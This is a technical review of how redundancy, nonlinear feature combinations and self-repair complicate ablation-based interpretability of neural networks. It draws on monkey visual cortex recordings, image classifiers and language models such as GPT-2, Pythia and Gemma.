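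A search that removes parts one at a time and keeps only those whose removal changes the output tends to find only one of the two inputs to an OR, because once it has discarded one input, the other becomes essential. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this failure in a toy transformer that computes an OR of two attention heads.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such combinations in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the indirect object task. They searched for important connections between components twice, first by removing connections and then by restoring them. They labelled a connection AND if it appeared only in the removal search, OR if it appeared only in the restoration search, and additive if it appeared in both. Removing one OR connection had little effect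 on the model's output, while removing two additive connections did significantly more damage than removing one. This check is partly circular, because the labels came from the same kinds of intervention. More informatively, the inputs to an OR almost always came from components with the same function, while the inputs to an AND typically came from components with different functions. Additive connections contributed much more to the output than AND or OR connections did, so a linear measure may capture a good part of what this model does on the task.

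### Correlating the decision with products

If d depends on a combination of features, we can treat the combination as a feature in its own right. Yang and colleagues define the *nonlinear choice correlation* as

C_R = corr(R(r), d)

with the task-relevant input fixed, where R(r) is any nonlinear function of the features, such as a square or a product of two of them.

Multiplying two units' deviations from their averages can reveal that a decision depends on their combination. Each unit here averages 1/2, so the product is 1/4 when the units agree and −1/4 when they disagree. For the XOR, the product's correlation with d is exactly −1. For the OR of independent features, the correlation is −0.577, and the two features and this product each account for a third of the variance of d. For the OR of identical features, the product is always 1/4, so it correlates with nothing and can't show which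 of the two duplicates the decision reads.

Yang and colleagues developed the measure because nuisance variables can force a brain to use combinations of features. For example, a model neuron might respond positively to a vertical edge that is light on the left and negatively to one that is light on the right. If both kinds of edge are equally common, the neuron's average response is zero for every orientation, but the square of its response is largest for vertical edges, so a readout can recover orientation by squaring. The product of two such neurons' responses is informative in the same way. In simulations, a readout that summed the responses produced strong ordinary choice correlations and nonlinear ones near zero, while a readout that used products produced the opposite pattern.

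For an optimal readout, the prediction has the same form as the one for single features:

C_R = d′_R / d′

Here d′_R is the discriminability of the statistic R. The derivation is the same, with statistics in place of features, and assumes that d is a weighted sum of the statistics.

Redundancy determines whether these correlations are large enough to measure. Ninety-five recorded units have 4,465 pairwise products. If all the products were equally informative and independent, and the brain used them optimally, each would correlate with d at only 1/√4,465, or about 0.015. But as with single features, adding redundant products doesn't shrink the correlations, and many products are redundant when a small sensory population feeds a much larger cortical one.

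The experimenter doesn't need to know exactly which functions the brain computes. Yang and colleagues trained an artificial network with two hidden layers to decode simulated responses that carried information in single responses, pairwise products and triple products. The network extracted 91% of the available information using its own nonlinearities, and its correlations with the products still matched the prediction. The match requires only that the network's function can be written as a weighted sum of the tested statistics. But a good fit is little evidence of how a network combines its features.

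### A test in monkey visual cortex

Yang and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a drifting striped pattern. The experimenters drew its orientation from one of two distributions with the same centre, either a narrow one (standard deviation 3°) or a wide one (15°). The monkey reported which distribution the pattern came from by looking at one of two coloured targets.

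Clockwise and anticlockwise tilts are equally good signs of the wide distribution, so a readout that added up evidence for clockwise tilt would fail. The best strategy is to choose "wide" whenever the orientation is more than about 5.5° from the centre in either direction, which gives the correct answer on 82% of trials. An observer can do this by estimating the orientation and squaring its deviation from the centre.

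Electrode arrays recorded 95 multi-unit responses (spikes from small clusters of neurons) at once, and the analysis used spike counts from half a second of each trial. Yang and colleagues tested single responses, their squares, and products of pairs. Before computing the squares and products, they removed the part of each response that a linear estimate of the category could predict, so that the squares and products would not repeat the linear information. They then compared each statistic's measured correlation with the choice to the optimal prediction.

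| | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices (ideal: 82%) | 74% | 76% |
| Agreement between prediction and measurement (r), single responses | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Agreement, squares | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Agreement, products | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Estimated efficiency of the readout | 0.75 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.04 |

Efficiency is the slope of measured against predicted correlations, and an optimal readout has a slope of 1. Monkey 2's readout was near-optimal, with a slope close to 1, which suggests that most of the information it failed to use was lost before reaching the recorded neurons. Monkey 1's readout was significantly less than optimal, and the prediction accounted for only 12% of the variation in its product correlations.

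The researchers used two shuffling analyses to find where the correlations came from. In one, they built artificial trials by drawing each unit's response from a different trial with nearly the same orientation, the same category and the same choice. This removed any internal noise the units shared, but the correlations still agreed with the prediction. In the other, they matched category and choice but let the orientations differ between units, and agreement for squares and products fell to between 0.04 and 0.11. The nonlinear correlations therefore came from variation in the stimulus rather than noise inside the brain.

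Orientation affects both the V1 units and the monkey's choice, so the squared response of any unit tuned to orientation can vary with the choice, even if the decision doesn't use that unit. As with single features, the optimal prediction also applies to statistics with a weight of zero. The data support the claim that the brain uses the kind of nonlinear information these units carry, and uses it efficiently in monkey 2, but they don't show which units or products the brain reads.

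The test was also not sensitive enough to show how the brain handles internal noise. An earlier analysis of the same recordings had found that internal noise influenced the monkeys' choices, but the effect was detectable only with a trained nonlinear model applied to the whole population at once. A poor fit would not necessarily have meant a poor readout either, because the brain may be adapted to natural variation that differs from the variation in the experiment.

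### The number of possible combinations

Testing single features for a correlation with d takes one test per feature. Combinations are far more numerous:

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4,465 | 138,415 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 167 billion |

Screening for one strong product is still feasible. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 million tests, detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 4,800 trials, compared with 780 for a single test. Recovering readout weights is much harder, because a regression on all 50 million products needs more than 50 million trials. If many products contribute independently, each product's correlation with the decision becomes too weak for the screen to detect.

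Testing every pair of features can still miss the relevant combination. *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017) uses a three-way XOR in which no variable is informative unless all three are analysed together. Testing combinations of every size is infeasible because the number of multi-way XORs grows exponentially with the number of features, as *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* points out. A hundred features have more than 10³⁰ subsets. The analyst therefore has to guess what kind of combination the network uses. Yang and colleagues expect their test to be of little use for tasks as complex as object recognition, where most of the relevant information lies in higher-order statistics.

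The obvious ways to shorten the list of candidates can miss features that the decision depends on. Discarding features that don't correlate with d removes both inputs to an XOR. Testing only pairs of features that correlate with each other would miss our language units, which are independent. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) found more generally that dependence between features is a poor guide to whether they are redundant or synergistic.

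Mutual information can detect any form of dependence, so the form doesn't have to be guessed in advance. But it is often summarized as the information in the whole group minus the sum of the information in each feature, and this difference can miss a combination. In an example from Griffith and Koch, two features carry the same bit about the output and jointly determine another bit by XOR. The redundancy and the synergy cancel, so the difference is zero.

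*On Explaining Confounding Bias* (2022) assumes that pure XORs are rare in real datasets, partly because feature-selection methods that make the same assumption work well in practice. Their success is reasonable evidence about the data that analysts usually study, but weaker evidence about the inside of a network trained to compute combinations.

A later layer of a network may already represent the combination as a direction in its activations, and a linear regression at that layer can find it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a toy model of networks that compute ANDs of their inputs and found that a linear readout could also recover XORs. The weights it reports for reading out an XOR have a sum of squares nearly six times as large as those for reading out one of the original inputs, so ridge regression will favour the single input when both fit the data equally well. That happens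 if the other input is off on every prompt, because the XOR then equals the single input.

Researchers who can intervene on the network can find the inputs to an XOR without guessing. They can switch off one feature at a time, which takes only 10,000 ablations per prompt for 10,000 features, and switching off either input to the XOR will have a large effect. The same procedure misses both members of an identical pair joined by an OR. To find those, researchers must restore features one at a time or remove them in groups, and Chen and colleagues warn that trying all possible groups quickly becomes intractable.

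## What happens when single units and features are removed from trained networks

If a decision averages thousands of similar features, removing any one should change it very little, but removing a large group should change it a lot. In an artificial network, researchers can check this by switching off units and measuring how much worse the network performs. The studies below measure reliance by removal, and several also test whether a single-feature measure identifies the features whose removal does the most damage.

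### Class-selective units in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested three image classifiers. The smallest read handwritten digits (a dataset called MNIST), an 11-layer network sorted small photos into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network sorted larger photos into a thousand (ImageNet). They gave each unit a score for *class selectivity*:

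(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most, and μ₂ is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

Class selectivity measures how much a unit's activity changes with the task-relevant input, so it is closer to the discriminability d′ₖ than to decision correlation, which holds that input fixed. Under an optimal linear readout, though, d′ₖ and decision correlation rise and fall together.

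Selectivity was a poor guide to the damage from removing a unit. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also counts small amounts of information that a unit carries about many classes.

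They removed units by setting them to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their average did more damage, although using the average did no harm in the first section's example. These units output zero whenever an input doesn't activate them, so zero may be a more typical value for them than their average.

Overall accuracy can hide some of the damage from removing units. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a follow-up study in which Zhou and colleagues (2018) removed class-selective units. Accuracy fell for particular classes, but gains in other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged.

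Leavitt and Morcos warn that redundancy can also hide damage, citing Meyes and colleagues (2019) and Amjad and colleagues (2018). Amjad and colleagues confirmed the 2018 result when they removed units one at a time, but selectivity appeared beneficial when they removed growing numbers of units.

### Removing more and more units

Morcos and colleagues also removed units in random order until none were left. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising individual images, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photos, the five that did best on new images also withstood removal better than the five that did worst. In these experiments, the picture of many small, replaceable contributions therefore fitted best where the network generalised well.

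*Dropout* is a training method that switches off a random fraction of units at each step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that it encourages a network to make only enough copies of its information to keep working without that fraction, which may not be enough when more units are removed. If a network holds three copies of some information, removing 30% of its units at random destroys all three only 2.7% of the time, but removing 80% does so 51% of the time.

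The results matched this reasoning. The researchers trained digit networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some on correct labels and some on shuffled ones. All of them lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Past that point, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than the others. Removing only one unit would have done almost no damage to either kind of network.

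### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos changed class selectivity during training instead of ablating units afterwards. They added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded selectivity, and then measured how well the trained networks performed.

In an 18-layer network, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, eventually to about 25% in the 18-layer one.

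Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalised networks had moved their selectivity into combinations of units by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. The penalty made these combinations less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. In those layers, near the output, a linear readout could still use class-selective combinations even though the individual units were less selective.

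These experiments show that a network can learn to classify images without strongly selective units, but an ordinary network may still rely on the selective units it has. For example, a spam filter trained without a link counter might do just as well by using other clues, while a filter that has a link counter could depend on it.

### Fifteen name features in GPT-2

The language-model evidence comes from four 2026 preprints. The models have between about 125 million and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so the results may not carry over to those systems.

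In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, where the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 9, at the last position of the prompt. For each of 16 names, at least one latent was strongly active when that name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the giver's name. The ten most selective latents perfectly separated prompts where their name was the answer from prompts that didn't contain it.

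Removing one of these latents lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and had almost no effect on other prompts. Munigety then removed several at once:

| Latents removed | Average logit difference | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

This ablation is weak evidence for Munigety's conclusion that the model has redundant pathways for this task, though it may well have them. The ten most selective latents belong to ten different names, so at most one of them represents the right answer on any prompt. Removing a single latent lowers the logit difference by between 0.30 and 1.16 on prompts where its name is the answer. If all 16 names are the answer equally often and the ablations don't interact, removing all ten should lower the overall average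 by 0.41, which is close to the measured drop of 0.39.

The joint ablation was therefore close to ten separate ablations on different prompts. Each prompt lost about one relevant latent, and the lead before ablation averaged 3.7 logits, so accuracy would have stayed high even without redundancy.

Removing the fifteen latents together had a small effect partly because other representations of the answer remained. The fifteen explained 31% of the variance in the activation, compared with 99.7% for the full autoencoder, although much of the remaining variance presumably has nothing to do with names. When Munigety tried eight names that the autoencoder had not seen in training, GPT-2 still answered every prompt correctly, and three other latents responded most strongly to those names. A better test of redundancy would remove everything that carries "Mary" on prompts where Mary is the answer.

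Among the ten latents, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects when removed (r = −0.56). With so few latents, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the negative relationship is uncertain, but there is no sign that removing the most selective latents has the largest effects.

Rewording the prompts gave clearer evidence that a model can rely less on a latent even when the latent still detects its name equally well. In sentences like "it was John who handed a drink to", the latents were nearly as active as before and still identified their names perfectly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42.

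### Removing a direction instead of a unit

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some MLP units compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". This made a few units easy to interpret. For example, one unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words.

Removing that unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 *nats*, the unit of loss when loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. A change of 0.001 nats changes that probability by about 0.1%, for instance from 50% to 49.95%.

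The distinction between function and content words could still matter a great deal if many units carry it. Suppose each unit i adds aᵢvᵢ to the layer's output x, where aᵢ is the unit's activity and vᵢ is a fixed vector. The amount of x that lies along a direction u of length 1 is

x · u = a₁(v₁ · u) + a₂(v₂ · u) + …

Removing one unit deletes one term of this sum. *Projecting out* the direction replaces x with

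x′ = x − (x · u)u

which deletes all the terms at once, regardless of which units they came from. If 1,000 units each contribute 0.01 along u, removing one unit lowers the total from 10 to 9.99, while projecting out u lowers it to zero.

When Oskin projected the function-word direction out of the first layer's output, the loss rose 148 times as much as it did for a random direction of equal norm. The factor was 228 for a direction that marks sentence boundaries. The increase was concentrated at the relevant positions, by a factor of 1.6 for function words and 4.2 for sentence boundaries. Oskin concludes that researchers should ablate directions in redundant networks, because ablating single units systematically understates importance.

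These ratios do not show how large the damage was. If removing a random direction does 0.0001 nats of damage, 148 times that is only about 0.015 nats, but if it does 0.01 nats, 148 times that is about 1.5 nats. Projection also removes anything else the network stores along u, which can exaggerate the feature's importance, and it leaves intact any copy of the feature along a different direction.

### When joint damage exceeds the sum

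Oskin also removed all the logical units from one layer at a time, and then from all 12 layers at once. Removing them from a single layer did little harm, except in the first layer, where they were crucial. Removing them from all 12 layers raised the loss by 5.16 nats, compared with about 3.5 for the sum of the single-layer effects. As a control, removing an equal number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint damage was not specific to the logical units.

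Oskin interprets the excess over the sum as redundancy, but loss can behave this way even when nothing is redundant. Suppose two independent features each contribute 2 to a logit difference d of 4 between two possible answers:

| Removed | d | Probability of the right answer | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 98.2% | 0 |
| Either one | 2 | 88.1% | 0.11 nats |
| Both | 0 | 50% | 0.67 nats |

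The joint increase in loss is three times the sum of the separate increases, although the effects on d add up exactly, because loss rises slowly while the right answer is far ahead and faster as the lead disappears. The distortion is greater for accuracy, which doesn't change until d reaches the threshold. The change in d is more informative, because the joint change equals the sum of the separate changes when units contribute independently, but exceeds it when redundant units are joined by an OR, as in the previous section.

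Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed groups of latents from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They used four tasks that the model had to work out from its prompt:

- repeating the word that followed an earlier copy of a sequence
- giving the label that goes with certain trigger words
- completing rules about invented categories
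- translating a word after seeing a few examples

They analysed the same layer with three types of sparse autoencoder. For each task, they selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples, and then removed all the selected latents at the last position of the prompt. Because they used only examples that the intact model got right, accuracy started at 100%:

| Task | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
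|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (5 removed) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Labelling | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Rules | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translation | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations, by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points. Each combination also had 20 control ablations, which removed groups of latents of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the latents were active. Average accuracy in the controls stayed between 92.1% and 98.7%, and in every combination it was higher than after the targeted ablation. The damage is therefore unlikely to have come simply from removing several strongly active latents.

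Removing nine latents together reduced labelling accuracy to 18.4%. This is good evidence for a large joint effect, but it doesn't show that the individual effects are small. Hoang and colleagues caution that some of the selected latents may not be necessary. All nine might contribute, or one might account for most of the drop.

Their selection rule could also pick latents that are active at nearly the same strength on every example, which a decision correlation would miss.

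Removing the same latent also tended to change different logits in different prompts. This makes sense for a latent that helps with copying, because the word to copy differs between prompts. A researcher who tracked only one word's logit could underestimate such a latent's importance.

### When the feature dictionary is responsible

The three columns of the previous table are for the same layer of the same network. Removing 78 latents of the ReLU autoencoder left accuracy on the rules task at 71.3%, while removing 20 latents of the Matryoshka autoencoder reduced it to 17.9%. Since the network and layer are the same, this gap must come from how the autoencoders divide up the activations and which latents the selection rule picked from each.

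Suppose the residual stream has a value of 10 along a direction that stands for "Paris". One autoencoder might represent all of it with one latent, so removing that latent reduces the value to zero. Another might split it equally between two latents, so removing one leaves 5. A third might represent only 6 of the 10 with one latent and leave the rest in its reconstruction error. If the experimenter keeps that error in the activation, as Hoang and colleagues did when they measured accuracy, removing the latent leaves 4. The last two cases would look like redundancy, although the network's activations before removal are identical in all three.

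Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined latents that respond to a single token and its close variants. They removed each latent wherever it was active in a sample of ordinary text and measured the change in its token's logit. In 178 of 208 layers, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed other latents of similar strength.

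The effects were usually small, however. Removing a latent from the largest group, content nouns, lowered its token's logit by only 0.063 on average, compared with 0.52 for numbers. With tens of thousands of latents, even weak effects can be statistically clear.

Cho and colleagues also measured what they call *recovery*. They applied the model's output layer directly to the altered activation and ranked all the tokens by score. A latent counted as recovered if its token's rank number no more than roughly doubled, for example from 10th to 20th:

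| Model | Autoencoder family | Latents whose token recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (one layer) | res-jb | 26.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 95.5% |

This measurement uses the same layer as the ablation, before any later component can compensate, so "recovery" here does not mean that the network repaired the damage. A high percentage means that enough support for the token remained in the activation after the latent was removed. That support might come from other features, or from the part of the same feature that the autoencoder had assigned elsewhere.

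Cho and colleagues emphasise the high recovery under LlamaScope and say the contrast with the other autoencoder families holds on the same base model. However, they used LlamaScope only on the two Llama-based models, so the models may account for some of the difference. The two Gemma-3-1B rows are a fairer comparison because the network is the same. Recovery there was 90.8% with one autoencoder family and 68.4% with the other. In Gemma-2-2B, the same two families differed by less than three points, so these results don't show that either family produces more apparent redundancy in general.

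The cause of these differences is still unclear. The researchers compared two autoencoders that differed only in their activation function and found a modest effect (p = 0.036), but in the opposite direction from the gap between families. They suspect the gap comes from other aspects of how the autoencoders were trained.

When removing a latent does little, a researcher can repeat the experiment with a second autoencoder trained on the same layer. If the damage changes substantially, at least part of the first result was due to the first autoencoder's dictionary. The researcher can also project out the token's direction, which removes everything along that direction regardless of how an autoencoder would have divided it.

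## How later components make up for a removed one

Removing a feature can do little damage because other features carry the same information, or because an autoencoder captured only part of the feature and the rest remains. Later layers can also make up part of the lost effect when they respond to the altered residual stream, which is called self-repair.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing two changes. One is the change in the logit of the correct next token. The other is the change in the ablated head's direct effect (DE) on that logit:

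self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda ablate it by replacing its output with the output it gives on unrelated text, which usually has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If nothing else in the network changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The formula gives only the net effect of later components. These components may depend on the head's output and perform worse without it. If the logit fell by 1.2 in our example, the formula would give −0.7, which Rushing and Nanda describe as downstream breakage rather than repair. If 0.3 of repair and 0.3 of breakage happened together, the formula would give zero, the same result as if no later component had responded.

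### The Hydra effect

Researchers first saw this behaviour in 2022, in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

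For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The expected drop was at least as large as the direct effect, since the removal might also damage later layers.

Later layers compensated for a removed layer in two ways. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the logit than it had in the intact network. They named this the Hydra effect. Several later MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less. At middle depths, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the amount of compensation closely tracked the removed layer's direct effect, which accounted for 92% of the variation across prompts. Nearly all of the compensation at that depth came from MLP layers.

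McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why an ablation alone can't distinguish these two responses. One component writes a signal x to the output. In the first version, a later component subtracts whatever the first one wrote, so the output is zero with or without the first component. In the second version, the later component does nothing unless the first one fails, in which case it supplies x. Removing the first component doesn't change the output in either version, but the output depends on the signal only in the second.

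Dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, since the Chinchilla model shows self-repair and was trained without dropout. The researchers who first saw self-repair in GPT-2 had suspected that dropout caused it, and dropout may still strengthen it in models that use it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a large part of a model to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, so Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads and measured the effects on general text. For Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they used a million tokens from its training data. They repeated the measurement in other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B, using less text for some of them.

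Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair. It was usually partial, so removing a head still lowered the logit somewhat on average.

The amount restored varied a lot from token to token, which the averages don't show. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the full loss on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M often had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to how much the logit changed when Rushing and Nanda removed the head. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to follow a simple rule or have a single mechanism.

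### Repair by rescaling

*LayerNorm* can help make up for a removed component even if no later attention head or neuron responds. As part of this step, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number S, proportional to the stream's length, before computing its logits. If an ablation shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains.

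For a head whose output affects only the final residual stream, the logit after ablation is S/S′ times what it would have been without rescaling. The change is therefore

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale accounts for the 0.19 of self-repair.

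Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the size of this kind of repair as (S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE), which depends mostly on the rest of the logit rather than on what the head contributed. If the head's direct effect were only 0.1 and S/S′ were still 1.02, the repair would be about 0.20, so removing the head would raise the logit.

Ablating a head that strongly supports a token tends to shorten the residual stream, because the head's output often points the same way as the outputs of other components that support the token. Rushing and Nanda checked this with a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream became shorter on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero.

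Across many layers and models, rescaling restored roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. The paper sometimes describes this as 30% of the self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect. It also limits each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Without these limits, a few tokens with tiny direct effects would dominate the average, but setting negative values to zero can produce a positive average when the true average is zero. For example, if half of the tokens were at 30% and half at −30%, the calculation would give an average of 15%. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

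Rescaling multiplies each logit's distance from the average logit by the same factor, so it can restore part of a logit difference but cannot change which token has the highest logit.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Other repair comes from components that were already partly cancelling the removed one's effect. Suppose component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N responds to P's output by subtracting 0.7x, so together they add 0.3x. If we remove P, N no longer subtracts anything, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. P's direct effect was x, so the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair, although no other component has started doing what P did.

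N is a *counterweight*, a component that opposes another component's signal in the intact network and opposes it less once that signal is removed. McGrath and colleagues found whole MLP layers that behaved this way. Rushing and Nanda found that much of this compensation came from a small number of neurons. In Llama-7B, they removed one late head and looked at the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of that effect.

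These are the neurons that changed most on each token, and the largest of 11,008 changes will look large even if many of the changes are haphazard. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the rest of the layer also responds, and they suspect that about 40% of its neurons change by small amounts that largely cancel out.

The neurons that compensate for a removed component also differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, the researchers listed the ten neurons that compensated most for its removal on each token, and no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. Averaging over prompts might therefore hide the importance of individual neurons, even if a few did most of the compensating on each prompt.

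### Copy suppression

The best-understood component that counteracts earlier ones is an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) explains its behaviour with the prompt "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

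To test this account, the researchers removed everything the head did except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions over a broad sample of web text. The head evidently does much the same thing on most text, although studies of single tasks had made it look as if it simply favoured wrong answers.

On the indirect object task, three earlier heads copy the right answer, "Mary", to the output, and the layer-10 head and a similar one in layer 11 partly suppress it. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three copying heads, the two later heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the total compensation by later components. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which contribute little in the intact network but start copying the name when the three heads are removed.

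The same two heads may have affected Munigety's experiment with name latents. Those latents were in layer 9, so removing one could have weakened the heads' suppression in layers 10 and 11. If so, the drop he measured in the logit difference understates what the latent contributed before later layers compensated for its removal.

It's less clear what the suppressing heads detect. McDougall and colleagues found that the direction that raises the predicted name's logit explained only part of the suppressing heads' response, which suggests that these heads don't respond only to the predicted name. The same direction had little influence on most of the backup heads.

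### Adding up the mechanisms

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) divides the repair on the indirect object task into three parts: weaker copy suppression, changes in all other heads and MLP layers, and the change in final scaling. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, removing the ten heads that contributed most to the right name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 and the other heads and MLP layers 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the change in scaling.

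Without rescaling, suppression's share is 0.32 out of 0.83, or 39%, the same as in GPT-2 small. The match is partly luck, because the two experiments removed different numbers of heads, but it suggests that copy suppression is important in both models. Rescaling's share of the repair was modest. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute even less to it, at most 4.5% of the responses to ablation that they checked. They studied true-or-false judgments in other models, so the importance of rescaling probably depends on the task and on what is removed.

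Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models that had learned from the same data in the same order. Because the best heads contribute different amounts in different models, the researchers estimated what would happen in each model after removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5. The smallest and largest models behaved very differently:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
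| Direct effect removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair from weaker suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Repair from everything else | about 0.18 | about 0.07 |
| Change in logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The small model recovered completely and gained slightly, while the large one kept about three quarters of the damage. Suppressing heads compensate by suppressing less, so the compensation is limited by how much they suppressed before the removal. The large model's heads had been suppressing much less than the small model's.

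The same trend appeared in another model family, OPT. Ablations might therefore be more trustworthy in large models, but the evidence comes from one task, and the largest model in the Pythia comparison has 12 billion parameters. Chinchilla recovered about 70% at 7 billion parameters, so substantial repair isn't confined to very small models, at least when one removes whole layers on factual prompts.

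Repair can also occur when a component is degraded rather than removed. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at deliberately poor 4-bit precision, the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### Iterative inference

A network's ability to recover from ablation is puzzling, because nobody removes its heads during ordinary use. Rushing and Nanda discuss one possible explanation, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. For example, several heads might be able to copy a name when one is needed. Normally, the earliest head copies it and leaves no error for the later ones to correct. If we remove the earliest head, the error remains, and a later head can correct it by copying the name.

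Some evidence fits this. Predictions usually take shape gradually across layers, and a model can remain fairly accurate without its last layer. When Rushing and Nanda gave the later heads in the name-copying task the input that the earlier ones normally receive, the later heads began copying names. In another experiment, some heads contributed less when their own output was added back to their input, as they would if that output signalled that the work was already done.

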